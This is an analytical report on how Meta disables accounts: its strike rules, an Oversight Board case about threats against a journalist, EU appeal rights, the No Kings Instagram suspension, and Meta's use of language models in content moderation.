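Meta was under pressure to protect children. American state attorneys general had sued it over harm to young people's mental health, and the European Commission had opened an investigation into child protection on its platforms. The petition cites both. When Meta cut back its automated searches in January 2025, it did so only for less severe violations, which would not include child abuse. It also had a reason to err on the side of banning people, because a missed abuser could harm a child and bring another lawsuit, while a wrongly banned user could usually do little but complain.

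This makes a link plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. To establish one, researchers would need to know when Meta changed its thresholds for child exploitation, and what share of appeals under that rule succeeded before and after. They would also need to compare those results with appeals under the rule on drug dealing, which attracted less public concern. If successful appeals rose just as much under that rule, a general fault in Meta's systems would be the more likely explanation.

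People can want Meta to protect children without wanting it to ban users permanently on first suspicion. Meta could suspend the account at once and have a person check the evidence before making the ban permanent. An actual abuser would lose access just as quickly, while an innocent user would lose the account for a few days instead of many years. Most of the complaints concern what Meta does after the suspension, so the rights of children and of accused users conflict less than they seem to.

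Having people review appeals would take a feasible number of staff. If a million banned people appealed every quarter and each appeal took ten minutes, Meta would need about 320 full-time reviewers. The number of appeals may be higher, particularly if spammers appeal too.

### Two routes to a permanent ban

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes two ways Meta disables accounts, in more detail than Meta's public pages do. One is the strike system. A first strike usually brings only a warning, and strikes expire after a year. Further strikes bring longer restrictions, until the account reaches a limit and Meta disables it. Severe strikes have a separate limit. Not every violation earns a strike, and for most rules Meta gives none for posts more than 90 days old.

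The other route to a ban requires only one violation, if it is severe enough, such as child sexual exploitation, a credible threat to someone's life, or certain kinds of dealing in dangerous drugs. Meta told the Board that it assesses these cases individually and considers "user behavior and recent activity". Some users say they lost old and popular accounts without any human involvement, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement unless Meta counts assessment by software as individual assessment.

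A rule that acts on a single violation is much more sensitive to rare errors than one that requires several. Suppose a system wrongly flags one permitted post in a million as child exploitation. Someone who posts 1,000 times has about a 0.1 per cent chance of at least one false flag, so among 100 million such users, about 100,000 would lose their accounts. If Meta waited for two flags and the errors were independent, only about 50 would. In practice the errors would not be independent, because a parent who often posts beach photographs may trigger the same mistake repeatedly. Waiting for a second video of child abuse would also be unacceptable, so a system that can end an account over one post needs a better check on that decision.

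Meta's published explanation of strikes is also confusing. On one page, Meta says a user may lose the ability to create content for 30 days after five strikes, but on another it says ten strikes. Neither page makes clear what happens on Instagram. Meta told the Board that it doesn't suspend Instagram accounts for violations. It only stops them from broadcasting live, and the next penalty is a permanent ban.

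### The journalist who knew people at Meta

In June 2026 the Board decided its first case about a permanently disabled account. Meta had referred the case, which concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face, and a third called her a "whore". Two others did not involve her. One used an anti-gay slur against politicians, and the other showed a couple apparently having oral sex on public transport and called for their deportation.

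The journalist got Meta to act by complaining to employees she knew, who twice escalated her complaints to internal teams. The first time, the company removed only the sexual insult and gave the account a strike. The second time, it noticed the threats and disabled the account, although the user had not reached the strike limit. She told the Board that the man had also stalked her offline and that his followers had joined in the threats.

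The Board upheld the ban on 4 June. It found no sign that the bullseyes were figurative and no public interest that could justify leaving them up. The man had 70,000 followers, and as with Donald Trump, the Board reasoned that a large audience made violence more likely. In this case, it decided that the risk outweighed any interest the followers had in hearing from the man.

The Board also called the permanent ban the least intrusive way to keep the journalist safe. That is probably right, because the threats were grave and the man had ignored many warnings, but Meta had never tried a penalty between temporary restrictions and a permanent ban. It had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days. If those seven did not overlap, he spent 210 days unable to broadcast live but still able to post a bullseye. The Board suggested putting such accounts into a read-only mode for a time,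 and said that earlier action might have given him more chances to change.

The Board was more critical of how Meta had treated the journalist. It said she had waited too long in danger, and that a target without friends at the company would have had "no recourse". SMEX, a digital rights group working in West Asia and North Africa, argued that a system that depends on personal contacts violates the principle of non-discrimination. Meta was right to ban somebody in her case and to lift the Canadian teacher's ban, but in both cases it acted because someone with influence asked.

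### What the banned users asked for

More than 750 people and organisations sent the Board comments that met its submission terms. Most of the comments had little to do with the threats against the journalist and came largely from users who said Meta had banned them wrongly or for reasons they could not understand. The Board's charter and bylaws do not allow it to hear appeals from banned users, so the comments gave them a rare chance to be heard.

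Some commenters said strangers had broken into their accounts and used them. Others said they had paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that promises access to support staff, and still could not get useful help. On the Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) comments page, a user in Thailand described a group of bird photographers who lost their accounts because software mistook feathers for something obscene. An American wrote that bans had cut off people who use Instagram to organise aid for immigrant families.

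The Board did not verify these stories, and some of the commenters may well have deserved their bans. But their main request did not depend on innocence, since someone who broke a rule still has a claim to know which one and to have her explanation considered. Granting this to 750 people, or to millions, would cost Meta money and give some guilty users longer to argue, but it would not silence or endanger anyone else. This public pressure was unusual because the crowd was asking for a fair procedure for each person in it.

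The number of comments was also some evidence. One person who reports an unexplained ban may be unlucky or lying, but when hundreds independently describe the same charge and the same instant refusal of their appeals, it is reasonable to look for a common fault. However, campaigners can encourage similar stories.

The Board answered with five principles for Meta and other companies:

- **Clear rules.** Companies should publish the number of strikes that leads to each penalty, and say which violations can end an account immediately.
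- **Reasons.** A banned user should learn which rule she broke, whether software was involved and whether a government had asked for the ban. She should still be able to see this after losing access.
- **Shared warnings.** Companies should tell one another about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.
- **Fair appeals.** Users should be able to explain themselves in writing, and humans should have priority in reviewing borderline cases.
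- **Public figures on bans.** Companies should report how many accounts they disable under each rule, by region and language.

The second and fourth principles would have most helped someone like the Canadian teacher. The Board observed that an appeal achieves nothing if it puts the same information through the same automated process. The third principle was aimed at people like the man who threatened the journalist, because he kept posting on other platforms. It also carries a risk that the Board did not discuss. If one company wrongly identifies a threat and the others trust its warning, an innocent person could lose several accounts at once. Each company should at least have to review the evidence for itself.

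Meta has little formal obligation to respond to any of this. Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued no formal recommendations, which Meta would have had to answer within sixty days. In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), posted when the Board selected the case in January, Meta promised to implement the decision, but this required nothing new because the account was already gone.

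### Appeals under European law

Users in the European Union already have a legal right to much of what the commenters wanted. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons for every decision against an account and clearly explain how to challenge it, as SMEX points out. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and forbids the platform to decide complaints by automated means alone. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decisions do not bind the platform.

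The rule against purely automated decisions is weaker than it sounds, because a reviewer who spends ten seconds approving whatever a program recommends may satisfy its wording. A banned user cannot tell whether this happened. The text box that Meta has promised the European Commission should help, because it will give a conscientious reviewer information the classifier did not have.

The best evidence from outside bodies comes from Appeals Centre Europe, which overturned about half of the removals it could review in the year to March 2026. That figure covers only disputes that users chose to bring, but it suggests that Meta and other platforms leave many errors uncorrected after their own appeals. Bans may be particularly hard to review because a user who loses her account may also lose the posts that would clear her.

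### The No Kings account

On 17 October 2026, Meta's systems took down the Instagram account of the No Kings Coalition, an alliance of hundreds of organisations opposed to Donald Trump's policies. The coalition was holding nearly 3,000 events that day to encourage early voting in the congressional elections. No petition or wave of reports is known to have prompted the suspension, and Meta never claimed that the coalition had posted prohibited content.

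The page disappeared at about 1:30 pm New York time. According to a letter from the No Kings Coalition (2026) to Mark Zuckerberg, it became visible again at 3:03, when Meta also admitted the error by email, but the administrators could not regain access until 5:41. Mijares Torres, in *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta*, writes that the coalition said full access returned at 5:33. Either way, the organisers lost their main channel to supporters for about four hours of a one-day event.

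Meta gave two explanations in two days. On Saturday, its spokesman Andy Stone said that accounts which "post, share or comment at very high frequencies" can trigger automated systems, and that this had happened to the No Kings account (quoted in TheWrap's *No Kings Instagram Account Disappears Amid Nationwide Trump Protests*). The coalition replied that it had posted only a few times in the previous 24 hours and had livestreamed to thousands.

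On Sunday Stone said the problem had been mainly with the account's reading activity. He said a tool using Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic, had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts at about four times the usual rate, and network security software had misclassified it as a bot. The New Republic's *Meta Defends Blocking No Kings’ Instagram in the Middle of Event* quotes him as saying that an automated re-review "an hour later" found the mistake and restored the account. He did not say which tool was involved, who was running it or why.

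Reuters' *Meta apologises for ‘No Kings’ Instagram blackout as organisers demand answers* reported that the organisers said this still didn't make sense. They said they had seldom posted, which answers Meta's first explanation well but not the second, because an account can read thousands of posts without publishing any. Their stronger objection was that they had received reports that other people's posts about No Kings and early voting were also hard to find that afternoon, which a security measure against one account would not explain. They also believed that Meta had restored the page only because of the public outcry. Meta's logs could settle that point by showing when the automated re-review began and whether an employee had started it.

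The coalition also asked whether Meta had been in contact with the Trump administration about the protests. Popular Information asked Meta a similar question for its article *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* and got no answer. The question was fair, since Meta had complied a year earlier with a Justice Department request to take down a Facebook page about sightings of immigration officers. But a refusal to answer is not evidence of a secret request, and none of these reports shows that anyone chose to silence No Kings.

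Even if Meta's second explanation is correct and the tool was reading Instagram too fast, Meta's software did far more than the problem required. It could have slowed or blocked the tool's requests and left the page visible to people looking for the nearest event, who had not caused the problem.

### Should No Kings have been on a protected list?

The Board's co-chairs criticised Meta three days later. The Oversight Board (2026) said Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the error. It asked why No Kings was not in cross-check, the extra human review that Meta can also give important civic organisations before a decision takes effect. Meta did not have to act on the criticism because it came in a public statement rather than a case ruling.

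Adding No Kings to the cross-check list might have protected the account on 17 October, but only if cross-check covers network security software as well as the enforcement of content rules. The Board does not say in its statement whether it does.

The programme also leaves Meta to judge in advance who is important. No Kings, a national movement whose events had drawn millions of people, was apparently not on the list. A local group would be even less likely to be included. In September 2026 Instagram had suspended the accounts of Albanian groups protesting against a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, and a spokesperson said Meta had disabled them "by mistake". A better safeguard would depend on what is at stake when the system acts. If an account has thousands of visitors at that moment or is organising events the same day, software could alert a person before hiding it,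 even if the account is not on the list.

Five Democratic senators asked Meta the same question about cross-check and wanted answers by 29 October, according to The New Republic's *Van Hollen Demands Answers From Zuckerberg Over No Kings Accounts*. State attorneys general also raised questions (IANS's *Meta faces scrutiny over political speech* (2026)). The coalition had asked Meta to guarantee human review within an hour whenever automated moderation affected content about the elections.

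In Brazil, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign complained that Meta was restricting his accounts before the October runoff. On 15 October the electoral court ordered the company to treat both candidates equally or pay a daily fine of about $98,000. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, reports that Meta then told the court a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. So Meta can arrange quick human review when a court insists, at least for two campaigns.

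It remains in dispute whether Meta favoured Lula's opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta blamed technical errors, but the electoral prosecutor's office replied that the errors differed between the candidates. A Brazilian newspaper also reported internal messages in which staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. However, an unintended fault can have unequal effects, and Bolsonaro's campaign also complained of unfair treatment. Lula won, and by early November the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

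### Language models in place of reviewers

Meta is giving more of these decisions to software. In March 2026, it announced that it would introduce more advanced AI to enforce its rules. Wallace, citing the Financial Times, reports that by June large language models had replaced people for about half of review requests, and that Meta aimed to automate 90 per cent or more for some kinds of violation by the end of the year. Meta told the newspaper that its models make 13 per cent fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10 per cent more violations, but some employees warned that the change was happening too fast and with too little oversight.

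An improvement of 13 per cent would be welcome but modest. If human reviewers got 100,000 of a million decisions wrong, the models would still get 87,000 wrong. The total also hides which mistakes became rarer. In this invented example, both of Meta's claims are true and more users lose permitted posts than before:

| Per million decisions | Human reviewers | Language models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
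| Violations caught | 230,000 | 253,000 | +10% |
| Violations missed | 50,000 | 27,000 | −46% |
| Permitted posts removed | 50,000 | 60,000 | +20% |
| All mistakes | 100,000 | 87,000 | −13% |

The reverse is also possible, or the models may have reduced both kinds of error. Meta would have to publish the two error rates separately for anyone to know. For bans, it would also have to publish the rate of false accusations under each rule that allows a ban after one violation.

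Platforms' automated moderation receives little independent checking. In an October report that Wallace quotes, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found that platforms had disclosed little about how their automated systems work or how they test them. It called relying on such systems as the main form of oversight during an election "an untested proposition". The Board has asked Meta for public measures of how effective its election work is, but says the company still mainly provides counts of activity, such as the number of accounts it has removed. European dispute bodies review only the individual decisions that users bring to them.

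The No Kings suspension is poor evidence for or against the new models. Meta says security software reacted to the speed of the requests. If so, even a model that fully understood the coalition's posts would not have prevented the suspension. The models matter more to someone falsely accused over a family photograph. A good one might identify the mistake from her explanation, which the older classifiers could not do. But if the same model made the original decision, she would still need a person who can overrule it.
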